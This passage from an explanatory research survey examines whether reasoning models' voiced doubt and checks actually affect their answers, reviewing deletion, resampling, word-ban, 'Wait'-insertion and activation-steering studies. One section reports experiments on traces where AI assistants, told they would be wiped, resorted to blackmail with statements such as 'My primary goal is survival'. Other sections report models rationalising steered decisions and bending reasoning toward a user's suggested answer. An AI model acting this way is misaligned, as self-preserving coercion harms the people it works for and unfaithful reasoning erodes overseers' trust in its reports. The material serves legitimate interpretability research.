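Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models with between 1.5 billion and about a trillion parameters. Most steps scored low and a few scored very high. The average score was about 0.03 for a distilled model with 7 billion parameters on AIME problems, with 6.4% of steps scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. On MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 is drawn from, the decorative share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

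Calculations made up the largest group of decorative steps, but some were checks. In one trace, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out more decimal places, which again round to 4.14. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005. The breakdown by type covers only low-scoring steps, so it doesn't show whether checks are decorative more often than other steps.

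There is more direct evidence that models can ignore their own checks. Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier text so that it was wrong but left a correct check in place, and in some cases the model still gave the wrong answer. They then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations at the check. The vector pointed from low-scoring steps towards high-scoring ones and, at the best layer, recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because in a related test, where the aim was to make the model disregard an altered step, random vectors alone corrected between 21% and 77% of the wrong answers.

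A step can score low even when the final answer depends on it, because the score relies on forced answers. In the earlier multiplication example, a model that can't yet output 408 gives it a probability near zero whether the line before reads 340 or 342, so that line scores near zero. This may partly explain why later steps tended to score higher. The problem is smaller for a check that comes after the model has stated its answer, since the model can then give that answer when stopped.

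Zhao and colleagues also deleted many steps at once. For Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. When they trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on traces with low-scoring steps removed, its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% and its reasoning fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% cut, but it is a cut of a third; 66% is roughly the share that remained.

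### Resampling from a sentence

Researchers don't need to force an answer if the model can finish its reasoning. For each sentence in a trace, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence there and carried on. They then compared the two sets of final answers to measure the sentence's effect.

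The new sentence often means the same as the old one, which makes the comparison uninformative. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded new sentences that were too similar to the original. The cutoff was 0.8, the median similarity in their data.

The experiment used a distilled model with 14 billion parameters and ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It covered two traces per problem, one that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong answer, with an average of 144 sentences per trace. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Checks such as "Let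 me verify" had smaller effects and mostly came in the second half of the trace. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results for planning and uncertainty.

This result is compatible with the idea that voiced doubt often has no effect on the answer, because the design leaves out the cases where it would have none. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems where the outcome was uncertain and scored only sentences that came before the answer converged, meaning before more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. After that point the answer is causally fixed, so any doubt is performative. Their result shows that doubt can matter a lot while the answer is open, but not how much of a model's doubt comes at such times.

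When the model rewrote a sentence that expressed uncertainty, the new sentence usually expressed uncertainty too, so the measured effect may reflect which doubt the model voiced rather than whether it voiced any.

One of the paper's traces shows that voicing doubt and the check that follows can have different effects. The question asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The share of continuations that end correctly falls up to sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck, and jumps at sentence 13, where it starts converting the number to decimal. Choosing a new method caused the jump, and forced answers did not reveal its effect.

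In another trace, doubt strongly affected the later text but didn't correct the answer. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model counted 187 and 98, subtracted to get 89, and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence made each of five later sentences of doubt or checking 25 to 32 percentage points more likely. The model had missed a 4 in the units column, so the correct difference is 90, but the trace still ended with a wrong answer. A test of the final answer alone could miss the effect of this doubt.

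Resampling also gives low scores to steps that the model would write anyway. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "important". A step may be necessary, so that the answer would change if the model didn't write it, or it may shift the expected outcome from what it was just before the step. A strong model working out a logical expression gets the right answer from any restart, so no step shifts the expected outcome, even if the model has to work through the steps to get there. This is probably one reason calculations had small effects in the resampling test but the largest effects with forced answers.

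### When the deleted idea comes back

If an experimenter deletes a check, the model may write it again a few lines later, so the deletion seems to have no effect even if the check was essential. A similar problem arises if the rest of the trace stays in place. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed single steps or replaced them with repetitions of "Let me think...", and the model could still recover the answer from the other steps.

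Macar and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly deleting the idea. After each resampling, they looked in the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it was close enough, they resampled from there and looked again. The number of rounds before the idea stopped reappearing is its "resilience". They then measured the effect of a sentence using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

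They used this method on a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They studied traces in which four reasoning models resorted to blackmail. When they replaced each sentence only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they kept the ideas from returning, sentences that made plans seemed more important than the rest. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", vanished after one to four rounds and had a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, about the difference between probabilities of 94% and 95% in the earlier example.

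The categories in this test don't include checks, so the test shows how much the correction can matter but not how checks would score. The correction may also introduce a bias, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. If the model never returns to a check during a run, its reasoning may have gone smoothly from the start, and its answers could differ for that reason rather than because the check was missing.

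Another problem with inserted text is that the model might never have written it. Macar and colleagues compared several ways of adding doubt, hesitation or ethical concern to the blackmail traces. They wrote some sentences by hand, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the rest, they resampled the same model at the same point in the trace until it produced a sentence with the right meaning. These resampled sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100% for some targets, while the effects of the others clustered near zero.

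In mathematics the pattern looked different. The table shows how often the model simply carried on with its previous line of reasoning, judging by the next 128 characters:

| Source of the inserted sentence | No immediate effect, blackmail (%) | No immediate effect, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 9.2 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 22.5 |
| Same model, same point | 11.4 | 32.3 |

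Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. If so, the effect of handwritten doubt is a poor guide to the effect of a model's own doubt, since the model responded to the handwritten sentences far more often. But the model's own sentences had the highest average effect in mathematics (3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.49 for the handwritten ones), so they may have had little influence in many cases and a large influence in the rest.

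### Banning the words

A cruder intervention is to stop the model from writing words of doubt at all. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, call this NoWait. At every step, their software lowers the scores of the banned words so far that the model almost never picks them. These are the results for three models trained by reinforcement learning:

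| Model | Test | Accuracy, no ban (%) | Accuracy, with ban (%) | Change in tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.3 | 95.5 | −30 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 71.3 | −16 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 68.0 | −31 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AMC 2023 | 90.0 | 96.0 | −29 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 69.3 | −26 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3 | 62.7 | −23 |
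| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.5 | 96.7 | −13 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3 | 83.3 | −16 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 64.4 | −14 |

The traces became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy went up about as often as it went down. Some of the accuracy gains may come from the token limit. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model hadn't finished after 32,768 tokens, and shorter traces are less likely to reach that limit.

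Other models lost more accuracy. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, which reasons about images, wrote 60% fewer tokens on one test, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. The distilled Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the words because they learned the structure of reasoning from traces full of them. Those models are also smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model in the comparison, so size could explain some of the difference.

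The ban tests only whether the model needs the words, because the model can still check its work without them. In one example, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar case, in which a model without its usual words of doubt noticed a contradiction, reread the problem and revised its solution. In that paper too, banning the words often preserved or improved performance across four benchmarks. Bans on random words or on equally common words had different effects, so the result doesn't come merely from having fewer words to choose from.

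The list of 17 banned words includes "but", "now", "other" and "any", which have little to do with doubt and which a model needs for ordinary reasoning. Other researchers use different lists. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), for example, compares this ban with one that covers 35 markers. *When Is Thinking Enough?*, which proposes a rival method, warns that suppressing all such words can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. This warning fits the losses in the distilled models better than the results in the table.

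### Adding "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a cue to reconsider instead of removing one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter chat model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. When the trained model tried to end its trace, they blocked the closing marker and added "Wait", so it had to continue. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but it recounted after the inserted "Wait" and found three.

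With this method, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth insertion, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

A comparison of different words is more useful for isolating the effect of doubt. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the closing marker twice and added either nothing or one of three words:

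| When the model tried to stop | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stopped | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| It continued, with nothing added | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| It continued after "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| It continued after "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| It continued after "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

With "Wait" added, the model solved one more problem on AIME, 14 more on MATH-500 and 9 more on GPQA-Diamond than when it was forced to continue with no added word. The word therefore did seem to affect what the model achieved with the extra text. But the model solved only one more problem on AIME, the same number on MATH-500 and four more on GPQA-Diamond than when it was allowed to stop. Much of the benefit of "Wait" came from preventing the damage that forced continuation would otherwise have done, and "Hmm" was nearly as good.

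*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the apparent link between longer reasoning and higher accuracy to runs where the researchers lowered accuracy by cutting the reasoning short. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results because the model could switch back and forth between solutions.

### How both results can hold

Banning words of doubt throughout a trace can leave accuracy unchanged, because the model can still check its work using other words. Adding them when the model would otherwise have stopped can still raise accuracy, because it gives the model another chance to find an error.

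The two experiments also started from different models. The models that still did well when words of doubt were banned had learned through reinforcement learning to check their answers often, and most of those checks probably confirmed the answer, as Kang and colleagues found in similar models. Muennighoff and colleagues' model was distilled, meaning that it learned from another model's traces. Wang and colleagues found that distilled models do worse without words of doubt, so the two experiments' results are consistent for this type of model.

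The benefit of extra checking also depends on the model's starting accuracy, because checking can repair only wrong answers. Muennighoff and colleagues' model got half of the AIME problems wrong but only 7% of MATH-500, where adding "Wait" brought no gain over letting the model stop.

Where the doubt occurs may also matter, given the contrast in *Oops, Wait* between a "wait" before the jump in the answer's probability and one after it. A ban removes both, so if most come after the jump, it will do little harm on average even if some of the earlier ones were essential. A "Wait" inserted at the end of a trace will usually come after the jump, so it should mostly produce checks that confirm the answer, with an occasional correction.

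Both sets of results are also small enough that they may partly reflect chance. On the two AIME sets, the ban changed the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning models by at most about one problem in 30, and the insertion raised it by two. Neither experiment rules out that a "wait" is useless in most traces but decisive in a few.

### Two checks that each look idle

Even a perfect deletion can be misleading if another step does the same job. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong and its trace contains two checks. One reworks the sum, and the other puts the answer back into the problem. Each independently catches the error 90% of the time, and the model corrects every error caught.

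| Checks in the trace | Chance that the final answer is right (%) |
|---|---|
| Both | 99 |
| Only the first | 90 |
| Only the second | 90 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either check alone lowers the chance of a right answer by 9 points, so each seems to have little effect. Removing both lowers it by 99 points. An experimenter who tested the checks one at a time and added the results would get 18 points, missing more than four fifths of their combined effect.

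One remedy is to average a check's effect with and without the other check. The first check adds 9 points when the second is present and 90 when it is absent, an average of 49.5. The second check has the same average, so the two add up to the full 99. This average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. The True Thinking Score is similar in that its second comparison weakens the earlier text. But it stops the model right after the step, so it can't account for a check that comes later.

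Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle steps that are each sufficient on their own. Some evidence suggests that such redundancy is common. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) corrupted one step at a time, regenerated everything after it, and scored the step by how often a successful trace then failed. Pruning the dispensable steps from ten traces raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88. Some of that rise is automatic, because dropping low-scoring steps raises the average, but steps can also become more important once their substitutes are gone.

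If the first answer had been right, these two checks could have looked useless whether one or both were deleted, like the earlier check of a correct sum. A full test would therefore involve planting an error and trying every combination of checks. A trace with ten checks has 1,024 combinations, which would take 102,400 runs at 100 continuations each. Comparing all ten checks with none takes only 200 runs, enough to show whether the checks affect the answer as a group, but not which ones do.

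## Changing the early answer and watching the reasoning that follows

Steering changes the model's activations instead of deleting a check from its text, and the model then continues writing from the changed state. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether an early answer that a probe can read affects what the model writes.

If an early answer does shape the reasoning, changing it inside the model should change both the conclusion and the argument for it. In the train example, a researcher would find the activations that go with 17:15 before step 1, push them towards 17:05 and let the model write. If the trace still ends at 17:15, either the early answer didn't determine the final one or the push was too weak. If the model writes that 16:40 plus 35 minutes is 17:05, the new early answer has caused an arithmetic error. If every step is right but the last line reads 17:05, the early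 answer has changed the final one without changing the written reasoning.

### How steering works

The researcher runs the model on many questions and sorts them by the answer it eventually gave. For each question, they save the activations from one layer at one token before the reasoning starts. They average these over each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction, v. When the model answers a new question, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

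h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards the other answer. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) for "yes" questions and (1, 2) for "no" questions. The direction would be (2, −1), and adding it with α = 1 would turn the average "no" activation, (1, 2), into the average "yes" activation, (3, 1).

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that steering directions worked best when taken from the last token of a prompt requesting a behaviour, just before the model began to write. Directions averaged over text that already showed the behaviour were weaker.

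The strength of the push, α, is harder to choose. If it is too small it has no effect, and if it is too large the text becomes garbled, so *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) keeps α within a range where the model's language stays coherent. By the formula above, α = 1 is already enough to move the average of one group onto the average of the other. The two main studies of early answers used values up to 20 and 30, which may push a model into states it never reaches on its own.

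### Flipping yes-or-no answers

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters as they answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers took the activations at the colon. They randomised whether A or B meant "yes" so that the steering direction could not simply stand for a letter.

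They first used the direction as a probe, scoring each new question by how closely the model's activations aligned with that direction. The table gives averages over the five models. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe score before reasoning |
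|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.75 |

The probe was almost perfect where written reasoning didn't help. It did much worse on logic, as expected if the models work out those answers while writing. But reasoning helped about as much on sport as on logic, and the probe still did well on sport. Gemma 2 9B fits that explanation even less well. Reasoning raised its accuracy on logic from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its probe scored 0.878 there, the best of the five. Activations can evidently hold a good deal of information about an answer before the model can give it reliably.

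Cox and colleagues then steered questions that the models had answered correctly, adding the probe's direction at every token of the response. More than half of the answers flipped. A model reduced to guessing between two options would also flip half, so they repeated the test with random directions of the same length, at right angles to the probe's. The flip rate for these tended to level off near 50%, and the probe's direction flipped more answers for every model and task. The gap was widest in the larger models, which the random directions affected less.

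The flip rates leave out responses with no readable answer. These became more common as the push got stronger, so at high strengths the rates cover a smaller share of the responses.

### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the traces in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It decided whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Cox and colleagues had it label 200 randomly chosen traces twice, and the two sets of labels agreed 81.5% of the time. These are the first labels:

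| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning: 5 | Non-entailment: 40 |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation: 47 | Hallucination: 108 |

In one case of confabulation, the question placed Mel above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model wrote that this meant Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. In a case of non-entailment, the model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

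If the early answer shapes the argument, one would expect confabulation. But more than half of the sampled traces had both faults, and their share grew as the push got stronger. Some of these traces were close to gibberish, so general damage to the model's reasoning probably explains part of the result.

The non-entailment cases are ambiguous for a different reason. Cox and colleagues suggest that the early answer influenced the final one without going through the written reasoning. But they were still steering the model when it wrote the final answer, so the steering may have changed only that token. They acknowledge this and note that stopping the steering just before the final answer would help distinguish the two explanations.

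A direction can be tied to particular words. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that removing an answer's direction from a distilled model made it write "impu" for "impus" and "wumpu" for "wumpus", both made-up words from the puzzle, but left its grammar intact. The directions that Cox and colleagues found seem more general. Translated into words, they tended to give concepts such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. A direct effect on the answer also can't easily explain confabulation, where the model states false premises before it answers.

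The result did not hold for GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tried. Its probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. So an answer that was easy to read before the reasoning began did not control the outcome, at least not through this direction. Cox and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the reasoning trace.

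### Deciding whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied tool calls, in which a model calls outside software to do a task such as looking up the weather. For each question, drawn from the When2Call and BFCL test sets, the model had to decide whether any of the available tools was suitable. The researchers left GPT-OSS-20B out of the steering experiments because its architecture needs a different technique, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from Cox and colleagues' failure to steer it.

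Before the model had written any reasoning, a linear probe could predict whether the model would call a tool, scoring above 0.9 in all four pairings of model and test set and above 0.95 in three. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time, so the model's decision may have changed in up to a fifth of cases.

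The paper describes no classifier trained on the prompt alone. The prompt lists the tools, and the list is sometimes empty, so the probe might mostly be detecting whether a suitable tool exists. *Why2Speak* gives a reason for caution, because its probe did little better than a text classifier until late in the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the probe scored 0.997 before the model had written anything. That model seems to have decided at once only when it could not reason first.

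For steering, Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from the last token before the reasoning and added it throughout the prompt and the response. They used 100 new questions for each test. The table shows the share of decisions that flipped at the highest strength:

| Model and test set | Calls prevented (%) | Calls induced (%) | Calls prevented, no reasoning (%) | Calls induced, no reasoning (%) |
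|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 | 18 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 | – | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 | – | – |

As a control, they steered with an unrelated direction of similar size, which separated "true" from "false" in a set of logic puzzles, and it flipped no decisions. This is good evidence that the earlier flips did not come from general damage to the model, but they tested only one control direction, whereas Cox and colleagues drew a new random direction for each question.

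Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. If the reasoning had no effect on a decision already made, switching it off should have made little difference. Part of the steering effect may pass through the text, with each steered sentence influencing the next. The effect may instead build up because steering acts on hundreds more tokens when the model reasons.

The decisions that flipped also seem to have been less settled. For every combination of model, test set and steering direction, the questions that flipped had longer traces before steering, on average, than those that didn't. When Qwen3-4B decided to call a tool on When2Call, its original traces averaged 537 tokens in the cases that later flipped and 208 in those that didn't. Long traces usually mean hard questions. Steering therefore worked least well on the quick decisions, which are most likely to have been fixed from the start.

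### Justifying the new decision or resisting it

Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered trace with the unsteered one and chose the category that best described the change. Adding up the flipped cases on which they agreed, over both models and both test sets, gives:

| Main change in the steered trace | Calls induced | Calls prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, default values or user intent | 108 | 4 |
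| Acknowledged an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Hedged or re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
| Argued one way, then changed direction | 4 | 32 |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

In one call that steering induced, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted that the request was about playing music, but treated the volume control as a play command and set the volume to 100. In a call that steering prevented, the user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. The probe had given a 99.9% probability of a tool call, but the steered model questioned whether it needed the state as well as the city, wrote almost three times as much, and asked for more information.

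Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the trace often rationalises the flip instead of resisting it. This fits the induced calls well, since 156 of the 161 traces contain invented support or dismiss an obstacle. It fits the prevented calls less well, since 61 of the 88 traces contain much more hedging or a visible change of direction. The task may explain some of this difference, because a model has to invent a reason to call an unsuitable tool but needs only a doubt to avoid calling a suitable one. The judges also knew which trace was steered and in which direction, which could have influenced their labels.

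In another 353 traces, the push did not change the decision, and the judges classified 104 of these as showing much more hedging or re-evaluation. One model, for example, questioned its plan to look up the weather in Quintana Roo because Quintana Roo is a state, not a city, but kept the plan. The added doubt may have helped models withstand the push, even though doubt that leaves a decision unchanged looks like performative reconsideration.

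Steering can also produce doubt just by making the text strange. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B ordinary questions while steering it towards unrelated topics. In 3.8% of responses, the model broke off with a remark like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a better answer. Without steering, it never did this in 7,892 trials. But when the researchers gave an unsteered model the opening of an off-topic response, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. The off-topic text was enough to trigger the correction, and some of the extra hedging in the tool-calling traces may have the same cause.

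An argument that fits the changed answer doesn't show that the model was defending a hidden decision, either. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that steering chat models to name a different tool worked 77% to 100% of the time on simple prompts. The models then filled in details that matched the new tool's format. Changing the name was enough to change the details, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. Steering a reasoning trace might likewise change one early sentence, with everything after it following from that sentence. A researcher could test this by stopping the steering partway through a trace and letting the model finish, but neither main study reports doing this.

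### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined a case where an expected answer changed one step of a model's reasoning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, a problem that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly. In the prompt, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8 so that the product would be 4.

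To trace where the 0.8 came from, they used the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It replaces part of the original network with components that are easier to interpret, then maps how the internal features of this "replacement model" contribute to an output. The map, called an attribution graph, showed that the 0.8 depended on the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. Suppressing the features involved moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the suggested answer in the prompt made the reasoning end at the new suggestion. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model took the square root of 64 to be 8, whatever the prompt suggested.

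This is more detailed evidence than a flip rate because it identifies which step changed. But it covers only a few hand-picked prompts, and the method can miss computations. It also doesn't explain why the model relied on the user's answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for similar behaviour on a larger scale. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and trained probes to predict when the hint would change the answer. They kept only traces that didn't mention the hint. A probe applied before the reasoning predicted the change about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace. The hinted option was easy to read from the activations at the start of the reasoning and readable again near the end, but accuracy was close to chance in the middle. Mirtaheri and Belkin did no steering, so their results don't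 show that these activations caused the change in answer.

An early answer can also come from the question alone. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Qwen3-8B had to advise whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there to be washed. Ten runs ended in "drive". In five of the six that the paper examined, a tool that describes activations in words still gave "walk" just before the model committed to an answer. Six runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that reasoning can sometimes overturn an early answer late on.

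### Long mathematical traces

Both main studies used decisions with two outcomes and fairly short traces. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and the trace often exceeds 10,000 tokens. A direction that separates "yes" from "no" has no obvious counterpart for AIME answers, so the flip rates may not carry over.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, avoided the problem by steering confidence instead of the answer. They tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Whenever a model proposed an answer partway through a trace, they added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probabilities of the digits. They used the difference between high and low ratings as the confidence direction.

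Adding this direction after a mid-trace answer shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and reduced the number of later proposed answers by about four. Subtracting it lengthened the rest by 2,511 tokens and increased that number by almost five. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. So in these traces, much of the doubt that followed a proposed answer depended on an internal confidence signal and had little effect on whether the final answer was right.

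Doubt earlier in the trace seems to have mattered more. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence from the first token, traces became 8% to 20% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. For Olmo 3 32B on AIME 2026, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but eliminated about half or more of the reduction in length.

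Cheng and colleagues caution that steering along a direction can control backtracking even if the model makes less use of that direction normally. For example, their distilled model's natural activations along the confidence direction did not correlate with whether it stopped at a given answer, although they did track how likely the next word was to be something like "wait". Steering along the same direction still made the model propose fewer answers and finish sooner.

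## Where the habit of voicing doubt comes from

If so much voiced doubt has little effect on the answer, why do models voice it in the first place?

One explanation is that models copy the habit from their training data. People write "wait" and "let me check" when they work through problems, and the data often includes traces from other reasoning models. If this explanation is right, models should voice doubt before any reinforcement learning, and how often they do so should depend on the data they were trained on.

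Reinforcement learning could also produce the habit, because it rewards a correct final answer and usually penalizes length little or not at all. If so, models should voice doubt more often as this training proceeds, even after the answer has appeared, and less often when the training penalizes it.

Checks may also be worth making because they occasionally catch an error, even if they nearly always confirm the answer. If so, models should check more where errors are more likely, and removing the checks should reduce accuracy.

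Finally, a model may voice doubt because its quick first guess conflicts with the reasoning that follows. If so, it should voice doubt most often when the guess and the reasoned answer differ, even if the reasoned answer is right.

### Doubt before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-AI's "aha moment" seemed to show that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reconsider. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, looked for the same behaviour in base models, which have learned only to predict text. On 500 MATH problems, several of these models wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", though Llama-3.1-8B did not. Some of these reflections confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one, while others changed a right answer to a wrong one or repeated without making progress.

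In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the reflection phrases occurred in responses with wrong final answers. This is weak evidence that reflection is useless, because the base model gets most problems wrong anyway. It scored 33.0% on MATH-500 when the same group tested it with a similar prompt in a later paper.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek-AI turned into R1-Zero, and found that it already voiced doubt. One response contains the words "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction looks like an imitation of human writing.

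R1-Zero voiced doubt more often than its base model. To see whether this helped, Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight tries and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. We would expect roughly this result if reflection made no difference, but R1-Zero may also have reflected more when an attempt was going badly.

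*Inherited, Not Invented* followed the word "wait" through the training of many open models. These are some of the results:

| Training stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after | MATH-500 accuracy (%), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: reinforcement learning from a base without the word | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8 → 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: fine-tuning on reasoning traces | under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8 → 89.5 |
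| OLMo-3 7B: second stage of pretraining, with reasoning traces in the data | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1 → 35.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B: reinforcement learning from a base with the word | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3 → 84.9 |

Reinforcement learning left the word almost absent in 17 of 18 runs that started from a base model without it, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18 runs. But 13 of 14 models without the word began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. This is evidence that models learn the word by imitation, at least in models with up to 32 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about how models learn to check their answers, since they can do that using other words or no words at all.

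Models can also learn to correct errors before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave partly trained models reasoning that led to a wrong answer, with "Wait," added at the end. Some of the models could then find the mistake.

### Learning to check from wrong solutions

Whether a model has the habit before reinforcement learning affects how much the training can improve it. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much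 more often than Llama did.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on traces that contained these behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama did as well as Qwen. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not produce this improvement, so the extra text alone was not the cause. Traces with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as traces with correct answers.

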